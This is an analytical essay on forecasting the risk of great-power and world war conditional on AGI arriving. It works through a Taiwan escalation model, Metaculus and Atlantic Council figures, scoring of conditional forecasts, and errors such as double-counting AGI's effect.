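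The group gave an 11% chance of a large-scale military crisis over Taiwan by 2030, and a 36% chance that China would gain control of the island in such a crisis. Multiplying these gives the first column of figures below.

| Outcome over Taiwan | Chance | US nuclear deployment | Nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| China attacks and gains control | 4% | 38% | 2.0% |
| China attacks without gaining control | 7% | 15% | 1.5% |
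| China doesn't attack | 89% | 3.8% | 1.2% |

Weighting the last column by the first gives 1.25%, consistent with the 1.3% baseline. The 2.0% comes from the network's figures for an exchange, which are 3.4% with American deployment and 1.1% without it:

0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1% = 2.0%

In this network, an attack on Taiwan affects the risk of a nuclear exchange only by making the United States more likely to deploy nuclear weapons forward. This implies that a war over Taiwan without that deployment would carry a 1.1% risk, slightly below the baseline, which is hard to believe. For the same reason, if an AGI race doubled the chance of an attack on Taiwan to 22%, the weighted total would rise only from 1.25% to 1.31%.

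Hu and colleagues warn against treating the inferred figures as standalone estimates. The network is meant for comparing escalation paths, and it leaves out cyber operations, strikes on leaders, failures of early-warning systems and simultaneous crises. AI could make war more likely through several of these, so the network would miss much of AI's effect even with an AGI scenario added.

None of the eight triggers in the study concerns AGI or the speed of AI progress. The study mentions AI only as one reason Taiwan's chip factories matter to the United States. The 2.0% therefore can't be used as an estimate of the risk of nuclear war during an AGI race. It also excludes any war between the two countries that stays conventional.

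The study's 11% forecast for a Taiwan crisis may be its most useful number for the earlier models. Over about five years, that is a little over 2% a year, well below the 5% to 12% a year implied by the invasion forecasts on Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket. At that rate, AGI is more likely to arrive before a war over Taiwan.

### Answers that nobody can score

Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does. Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true, so if AI progress is slow through 2030, they won't learn whether the forecasts that assumed rapid progress were much too high or much too low.

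Prediction markets refund bets on a conditional question when the condition fails. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives this inconvenience as one reason markets have been slow to offer such questions. LEAP's fivefold ratio is even harder to test than either of the two forecasts it compares, because the slow and rapid scenarios can't both happen.

If a catastrophe is unlikely, its absence does little to show which forecast was better, even when AI progresses at the speed the forecasts assumed. Suppose progress is rapid and no catastrophe happens by 2050. A forecaster who put the risk at 1% gave that outcome a 99% chance, and one who put it at 5% gave it 95%. The outcome favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only 1.04 to one, so it should barely change anyone's view of which forecast was better.

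Researchers can instead test the same people on more common events under the same condition. LEAP's median expert predicts that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will be $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Researchers may be able to test one of these predictions once the 2031 figures are out. If the prediction for rapid progress proved accurate, that would be some evidence that the panel understands such a world, though crime is a limited guide to war.

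Forecasters can also use conditions that resolve soon. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophic risks. The models put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.47%. They also predict the best score any AI will have on a capabilities index six months later, then repeat their risk forecasts assuming a score at the top quarter of their expectations. That assumption multiplies the 2030 figure by 1.42, to about 0.67%. In March 2027, researchers will know the score and can see how the forecasts actually changed.

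For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. These estimates can be used to test whether the forecasters later change their minds as they said they would.

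McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on how much an answer would change a forecaster's estimate and how likely that answer is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of war at 10%. One warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and would raise the estimate to 30% if it appeared and lower it to 5% if it didn't. The average change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. Another sign would raise the estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance of appearing, so the average change is 1 point. The first sign is therefore more useful for a forecaster with limited time to watch for.

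Nine of the 13 interview questions tested were more informative than any of the ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms used for comparison. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual.

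McCaslin and colleagues propose checking from 2030 whether forecasters update by as much as they expected. If they don't, their conditional answers were probably a poor record of what they believed. If they do, they have been consistent but could still be wrong about the final outcome. The sample was very small, and the forecasters had to answer quickly.

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, to test AI forecasters. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play it out many times to measure how often war follows with and without the change. This could show whether a forecaster is worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. When the institute compared the two about a year ago, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, though AI has improved a lot since then.

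### The record of long-range forecasts

Forecasts of ordinary events over short periods are often good. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, with horizons from hours to years. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

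AI is one of the subjects that forecasters have predicted poorly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the likelihood of long-term dangers and nearer developments. The institute acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to AI outcomes that then occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%.

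LEAP's experts have made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and AI solved one in 2026.

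These errors matter less for a conditional forecast than for an ordinary one. LEAP's rapid scenario specifies the speed of progress, so a panelist who thought rapid progress very unlikely could still sensibly estimate the risk of war if it happened. Underestimating the speed mainly distorts the probability assigned to each scenario, which readers can replace with their own. But panelists who never expected rapid progress may not have thought carefully about what governments would do if it happened, and a forecast of war depends heavily on that.

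There is very little direct evidence on how accurate geopolitical forecasts are over decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups forecast which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons. The 1997 group also forecast border changes, including successful secessions.

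Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast their subject better than other participants did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes did no better than others on theirs, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, and errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation. Forecasting great-power war is probably more like forecasting border disputes, because both depend on when governments decide to use force. Great-power war is also much rarer, so forecasters have had fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

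The 1997 group also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The other participants' ten-year figure is equivalent to 1.4% a year. At that rate, the probability over a century would be 75%, compared with the 42% they gave. They may have expected the danger to fall, but Tetlock and colleagues found a similar pattern on the other topics, where many people raised their estimates too little as the period grew. A yearly rate calculated from a long-range forecast may therefore be lower than the forecaster's short-range answers imply.

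The specialists gave lower estimates than the other participants, and they scored better because nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists' average Brier score for those two periods would have been 0.85, worse than the other participants' 0.73. Because we can observe only one history, the specialists' lower estimates could reflect either insight or luck.

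Participants who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile also gave much higher chances of nuclear war, with a correlation of 0.77 for the 100-year question. A conditional forecast of war after AGI might depend just as much on what the forecaster already believed about deterrence. Choosing the people with the best record wouldn't resolve this, because the specialists and the other participants gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years.

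## How conditional and unconditional war figures get confused

Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a third world war at 22% before 2050 and at 8% by five years after AGI arrives. They also give a 49% chance that fighting between the United States and China will kill at least 100 people before 2050. These figures describe different events, cover different periods and rest on different assumptions about AI, so they don't show that AGI makes world war less likely or that the forecasters contradict themselves.

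### What the forecasts cover

About 3,300 people have answered Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* The play-money market Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?* copies its criteria. Under those criteria, the countries involved must together have at least 30% of world GDP, adjusted for price differences, or at least half of the world's population, and the war must kill at least 10 million people, including civilians. A country counts as involved if it suffers or directly causes at least 1,000 deaths in combat.

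The United States and China produce about a third of the world's output on this measure, so a war between them could meet the first condition even if no other country joined. But if it killed two million people, it would be a great-power war and not a world war. The criteria for a world war don't require great powers to fight each other, so a war in which they all fought on the same side could count as one.

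The 8% comes from 60 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* In late 2025 it appeared next to the 49% in a list of related questions under the site's *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025). An earlier forecast from 37 people was 10%, with a range of 3% to 20%. Metaculus showed a mean of 13.5% at about the same time, so a few people must have given much higher figures than the rest.

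The 49% comes from 87 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China* (2021). In January 2025 the figure was 44.5%, from 79 forecasters. Sinking one warship could meet the question's threshold of 100 deaths without a war. MetaculusOutlooks and TomL (2021) asked specifically about a war in *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, and the forecast was 15% in November 2025.

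| Event | Period | AI condition | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World war that kills at least 10 million | Before 2050 | None | 22% | about 3,300 |
| World war | Until five years after AGI | AGI arrives and doesn't cause human extinction | 8% | 60 |
| US–China fighting that kills at least 100 | Before 2050 | None | 49% | 87 |
| US–China war | Before 2035 | None | 15% | 575 |
| US–China war | Before 2050 | None | 15% | 60 |

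The two forecasts for US–China conflict before 2050, 15% for a war and 49% for a deadly clash, are compatible. If every war between the two countries would kill at least 100 people, the forecasts imply that a clash has a 31% chance of being part of a war (0.15/0.49), so most clashes would stop short of war.

People sometimes confuse forecasts of different wars. A commenter on the forum post *War between the US and China* objected that the post used the wrong forecast for a US–China war. The forecast covered a war between any two of the ten countries that spend most on their militaries. Those countries, which include Russia, India and Japan, form 45 pairs, and the commenter thought some other pairs were about as likely to fight as the United States and China.

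### Does the five-year question include wars before AGI?

The wording "will there have been" suggests that the question counts any world war up to five years after AGI, including one before AGI. But a forecaster could also read it as covering only the five years after AGI, which would give the 8% very different implications.

The 8% forecast can make the years around AGI look safer or more dangerous than average, depending on when the period it covers starts. At one point in 2025, the Metaculus median for the first general AI was July 2032. Five years after that is July 2037, almost 12 years after the forecast was made. An 8% chance of war over 12 years is about 0.7% a year, which is lower than the roughly 1% a year implied by a 22% chance before 2050. If the forecast covers only the five years after AGI, 8% is about 1.7% a year, which is higher.

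The question also assumes, though its title doesn't mention it, that AGI does not cause human extinction. All 33 questions in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) series make this assumption unless they specify otherwise. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of extinction by five years after AGI at 1%, so removing the assumption would barely change the 8%. It would become 7.9% if extinction never involved a world war and 8.9% if it always did.

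The condition matters much more to someone who thinks extinction is likely. *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, which announced the series, gives its author's personal "p(doom)", an informal term for the chance of an AI catastrophe, as about 60%. At that probability of extinction, the 8% applies to only 40% of possible futures, so the overall chance of a world war could be anywhere from 3.2% to 63.2%. The post also advises readers to examine forecasters' reasoning on some long-term questions before giving their predictions much weight.

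A related question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), is scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2036, which leaves the full five years only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. The date may be a placeholder, but if forecasters took it literally, their forecasts would cover only futures in which AGI arrives by then.

### Leaving out the condition

Leaving out the words after "if" turns a conditional forecast into a much stronger one. On Metaculus, forecasters gave a 75% chance that Taiwan's allies would provide direct military support if fighting between China and Taiwan killed at least 100 people before 2050. A careless headline could report this as a 75% chance that other countries will help defend Taiwan. The forecast for such fighting was 70%, so the chance that both happen is:

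0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%

Quoting the illustrative 33.0% as the overall risk of war, when it applies only if AGI arrives in time, would be the same mistake.

### Comparing different periods

A forecast for a short period can make war look less likely than one for a long period, even when the risk per year is slightly higher. In November 2025, the page for the question by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL also showed a 2.5% chance of active warfare between the United States and China before 2027. That is a sixth of the 15% chance of war before 2035, but it covers only about 13 months. Converted to constant yearly rates, the forecasts are 2.2% a year before 2027 and 1.8% a year before 2035.

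If the 15% forecasts for war before 2035 and before 2050 used the same definition of war and came from the same person, they would imply no risk between those dates. At a constant 1.8% a year, the chance of war before 2050 would be about 35%. The forecasts are probably inconsistent because different people answered the two questions, as one had 575 forecasters and the other only 60.

People also compare yearly rates directly with totals. A 22% chance of world war before 2050, spread over the 23 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2049, is about 1.1% a year. The illustrative transition window's rate of 5% a year is much higher, though it might seem mild next to 22%. That rate would give an 18.1% chance of war in four years and a 68% chance in 23.

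"Five years after AGI" is harder to convert because its date depends on when AGI arrives. The table uses the illustrative window and the assumption that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.

| AGI arrives | War by five years after AGI | War in those five years, if none earlier | War by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 22.1% | 12.2% | 33.0% |
| End of 2045 | 33.0% | 12.2% | 33.0% |
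| End of 2060 | 42.3% | 12.2% | 21.3% |

If a forecast of war by five years after AGI includes wars that start before AGI, the probability rises when AGI comes later, because there are more years in which a war could start. Such a forecast could therefore fall when timelines shorten, even if nobody has become more optimistic about AGI.

To compare the 8% with the 22%, a reader has to add the years that the five-year question leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI arrives in July 2032 and the rate of world war is 1% a year in all the missing years. If the 8% already includes wars before AGI, only the 12.5 years from July 2037 to the end of 2049 are missing:

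1 − 0.92 × exp(−0.125) = 18.8%

If the 8% covers only the five years after AGI, the 5.5 years before AGI are missing too:

1 − 0.92 × exp(−0.18) = 23.2%

The 22% lies between these results, so one person could hold both the 8% and 22% forecasts without contradiction. The calculation uses a single date for AGI, but the two forecasts would still be compatible if it used a range of dates.

### What "40% of experts" means

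*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 40% of respondents to an Atlantic Council survey expected a world war within ten years. The Washington think tank surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from its network in November and December 2025. About half were American, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. The survey described a world war as a multifront conflict among great powers and did not require the 10 million deaths that Metaculus does.

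The 40% is a share of people, but readers can easily mistake it for a probability. A 40% probability would imply a rate of 5.1% a year, which is as high as the rate in the illustrative window but lasts a whole decade. If that rate continued to the end of 2049, the chance of world war would be 69%, about three times the Metaculus forecast.

Suppose respondents expect a war whenever they think it more likely than not. If 40% of them put the chance at 60% and the rest put it at 10%, the average is 30%. If 40% put it at 90% and the rest at 40%, the average is 60%. In both cases, 40% of respondents expect a war. Given only that figure, the average probability could be anywhere from about 20% to about 70%, and the median would be below 50%.

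Changes in the share are also hard to interpret. The proportion who expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose from 50% to 65% and then 70% over three annual surveys. Aylward and colleagues describe this as a sign that an attack is becoming more likely. It may be, but if many respondents already put the probability close to 50%, small changes in their estimates could have moved a large share of them past that threshold. The group also changed, from nearly 300 people in the first of these surveys to 447 in the latest.

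The share of respondents who expected a world war barely changed from the previous year, when the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) also reported 40%. Opinions may still have shifted, because the share would be the same if everyone who expected a war had raised their estimate of its probability from 60% to 90%.

Some of the survey's percentages apply only to a subset of respondents. Among those who expected a world war, 43% thought it would probably start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. That 43% is only about 17% of all respondents, so it would be badly wrong to say that 43% of experts expect a world war over Taiwan.

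In the same survey, 58% expected AGI by 2036 and 40% expected a world war. These totals don't show that experts expect AGI to bring a war, because they don't show how the two beliefs are related. The figures add up to 98%, so it is possible that nobody expected both. It is also possible that everyone who expected a war expected AGI too.

The survey's purpose is another reason not to treat its results as probabilities. The introduction to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the full report on the survey, describes foresight as preparing for many possible futures instead of predicting one. The survey may be a good guide to what worries strategists, but it doesn't provide a rate of war to use in a model.

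### Counting AGI twice

The forecasters may already have accounted for AGI in the 22%, so someone who raises that figure because they believe AGI makes war more likely may be counting the same risk twice. On Metaculus, the factors listed as making a world war more likely include "AGI/ASI coming soon" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The list doesn't show how much AI contributes to the 22%, or whether every forecaster considered it. But the question isn't conditional on AI, so a careful forecaster would include futures with and without AGI.

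Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving before 2050 and makes world war 1.55 times as likely over the whole period. The figure of 1.55 is illustrative and comes from the window model, where the chance of war is 33.0% with AGI and 21.3% without it. Write q for the chance of world war without AGI. The law of total probability then gives:

22% = 0.6 × q + 0.4 × 1.55 × q = 1.22 × q

If the overall chance of world war is 22%, the chance of AGI is 40%, and world war is 1.55 times as likely with AGI as without it, then the chance of world war without AGI is 22% / (0.4 × 1.55 + 0.6), or 18.0%. The chance with AGI is 1.55 times that, or 28.0%. Weighting the two by the chance of each case gives the overall figure again, since 0.4 × 28.0% + 0.6 × 18.0% = 22%.

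Multiplying the 22% by 1.55 to get 34.1% double-counts AGI's effect, because it treats the overall risk as the risk without AGI. If the risk with AGI were 34.1%, the risk without it would have to be 13.9% for the overall risk to remain at 22%. AGI would then multiply the risk by about 2.5 instead of 1.55.

A reader might instead keep 22% for futures without AGI and use 34.1% for futures with it. The overall risk then becomes 26.8%, which is no longer the Metaculus forecast the reader started with but a new one almost five points higher. The new forecast could be sensible for someone who thinks the Metaculus crowd ignored AI completely.

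The size of the error depends on how likely the crowd thinks AGI is. The table keeps the 22% and the 1.55 multiplier fixed.

| Chance of AGI before 2050 | World war without AGI | World war with AGI | Error from using 34.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.8% | 30.7% | 3.4 points |
| 40% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 6.1 points |
| 70% | 15.9% | 24.6% | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 14.7% | 22.8% | 11.3 points |
| 98% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 11.9 points |

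As AGI becomes more certain, the overall risk of war gets closer to the risk with AGI, so confusing the two causes a smaller error. But double counting causes a larger error, because the 22% already includes more of AGI's effect. Someone who considers AGI almost certain should leave the 22% nearly unchanged.

Splitting the crowd's forecast into a risk with AGI and a risk without it requires the crowd's own probability of AGI. The 40% figure matches LEAP's experts, but Metaculus forecasters expect general AI much sooner, with a 75% chance by October 2036. If the people who forecast war have similar views to those who forecast AGI, they might give it about a 90% chance by 2050. The chance of world war would then be 22.8% with AGI and 14.7% without it. A reader who accepts those two figures but gives AGI only a 40% chance would get an overall risk of 18.0%, below the crowd's 22%.

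### A test for consistency

An unconditional probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. If someone gives a 34.1% chance of war with AGI and a 22% chance without it, their overall figure must be above 22% unless they give AGI no chance of arriving.

A stricter version checks the weights too. Write U for the overall chance of war, w for the chance with AGI and q for the chance without it. The implied probability of AGI is:

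P(AGI) = (U − q) / (w − q)

If a forecaster puts the chance of great-power war at 28% if AGI arrives within a given period, 18% if it doesn't, and 22% overall, those figures imply a 40% chance that AGI arrives in that period, because 22% is 40% of the way from 18% to 28%. If the forecaster has said elsewhere that AGI is 80% likely over the same period, at least one of the four figures must be wrong.

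The test can also reveal that two forecasts don't belong together. Suppose a reader takes the 8% as the chance of world war before 2050 given AGI, and thinks AGI is 90% likely by then. For the overall chance to be 22%, the chance without AGI would have to be:

(0.22 − 0.9 × 0.08) / 0.1 = 148%

No probability can be above 100%, so the reader must have combined figures for different things. With a 40% chance of AGI, the same calculation gives 31.3%, which is possible but would make AGI appear to greatly reduce the risk of war. A forecast can therefore produce a probability below 100% and still mix up figures for different periods.

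The test works for one person's beliefs, at one time, about one event over one period. Group medians also pass it, as LEAP's catastrophe forecasts do, if everyone in the group is consistent and thinks AGI raises the risk. Medians can fail it if members disagree about whether AGI raises or lowers the risk, even when each person is consistent.

Similarly, a longer period can't have a lower chance of war than a shorter one it contains, and a large war can't be more likely than a category that includes it. Manifold's world war market breaks the first rule, with a 60% chance of a start before 2036 and 50% before 2038. Hardly anyone has traded on it, and most of its other dates are at exactly 50%, so its prices contain almost no information.

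### Why the confusion lasts

Forecasts of very different things use the term "World War." It appears in the titles of two of the Metaculus questions, and the Atlantic Council uses it for a conflict with no minimum number of deaths. Lists of related questions show only a title, a percentage and the number of forecasters. The title "Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?" doesn't include a date, a definition of a world war or any mention of extinction.

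Readers who already expect AGI soon have less reason to notice a missing condition. To someone who is 98% sure that AGI will arrive before 2050, "the chance of world war before 2050" and "the chance of world war before 2050 if AGI arrives" are almost the same. That reader may then repeat the conditional figure to someone who gives AGI a 40% chance, for whom the two figures differ by six percentage points.

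A forecaster could give AGI a 98% chance of arriving by 2050 but only a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If they estimated the chance of war by 2030 assuming AGI arrives by then, they would still need to state that assumption, even though they are nearly certain of AGI by 2050.

### What a war figure should state

A war estimate first needs a precise definition of the event, because "great-power war" and "world war" are too vague. A usable definition covers which countries must fight, whether they must be on opposite sides, how many people must die, and whether civilian deaths count. In a large war, counting civilian deaths could determine whether the total passes the threshold.

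It also needs a start date for the war, and a rule for wars that grow out of earlier ones. If two conflicts merge into a world war, Manifold's market dates the war from the earliest fighting in either. Under that rule, a world war that developed in 2033 from a regional conflict begun in 2029 would count as starting in 2029. If AGI arrived in 2031, the war would count as starting before AGI, even if the great powers joined only after AGI arrived.

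A forecast's horizon should be a calendar date where possible. If the horizon is set relative to AGI, such as "five years after AGI", the forecaster should say whether wars before AGI count and give a distribution of dates for AGI's arrival. Without this information, readers can't convert the figure into a yearly rate or compare it with a forecast for 2050.

A forecaster who makes a war estimate conditional on AGI should define AGI, give the date by which it must arrive, and state any further assumptions, such as human survival. The forecaster should also say whether the arrival date is observed or imposed. If the estimate has no condition, the forecaster should say so, since readers will otherwise guess.

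Last, a conditional figure should come with the probability of its condition, from the same forecaster and for the same period. An unconditional forecast should also come with the probability of AGI, so that readers who disagree about timelines can adjust it. In full, the illustrative forecast gives a 26.0% chance that direct, large-scale fighting between great powers starts between the end of 2026 and the end of 2050. It also gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2050, and the chance of such fighting is 33.0% if it does and 21.3% if it doesn't.
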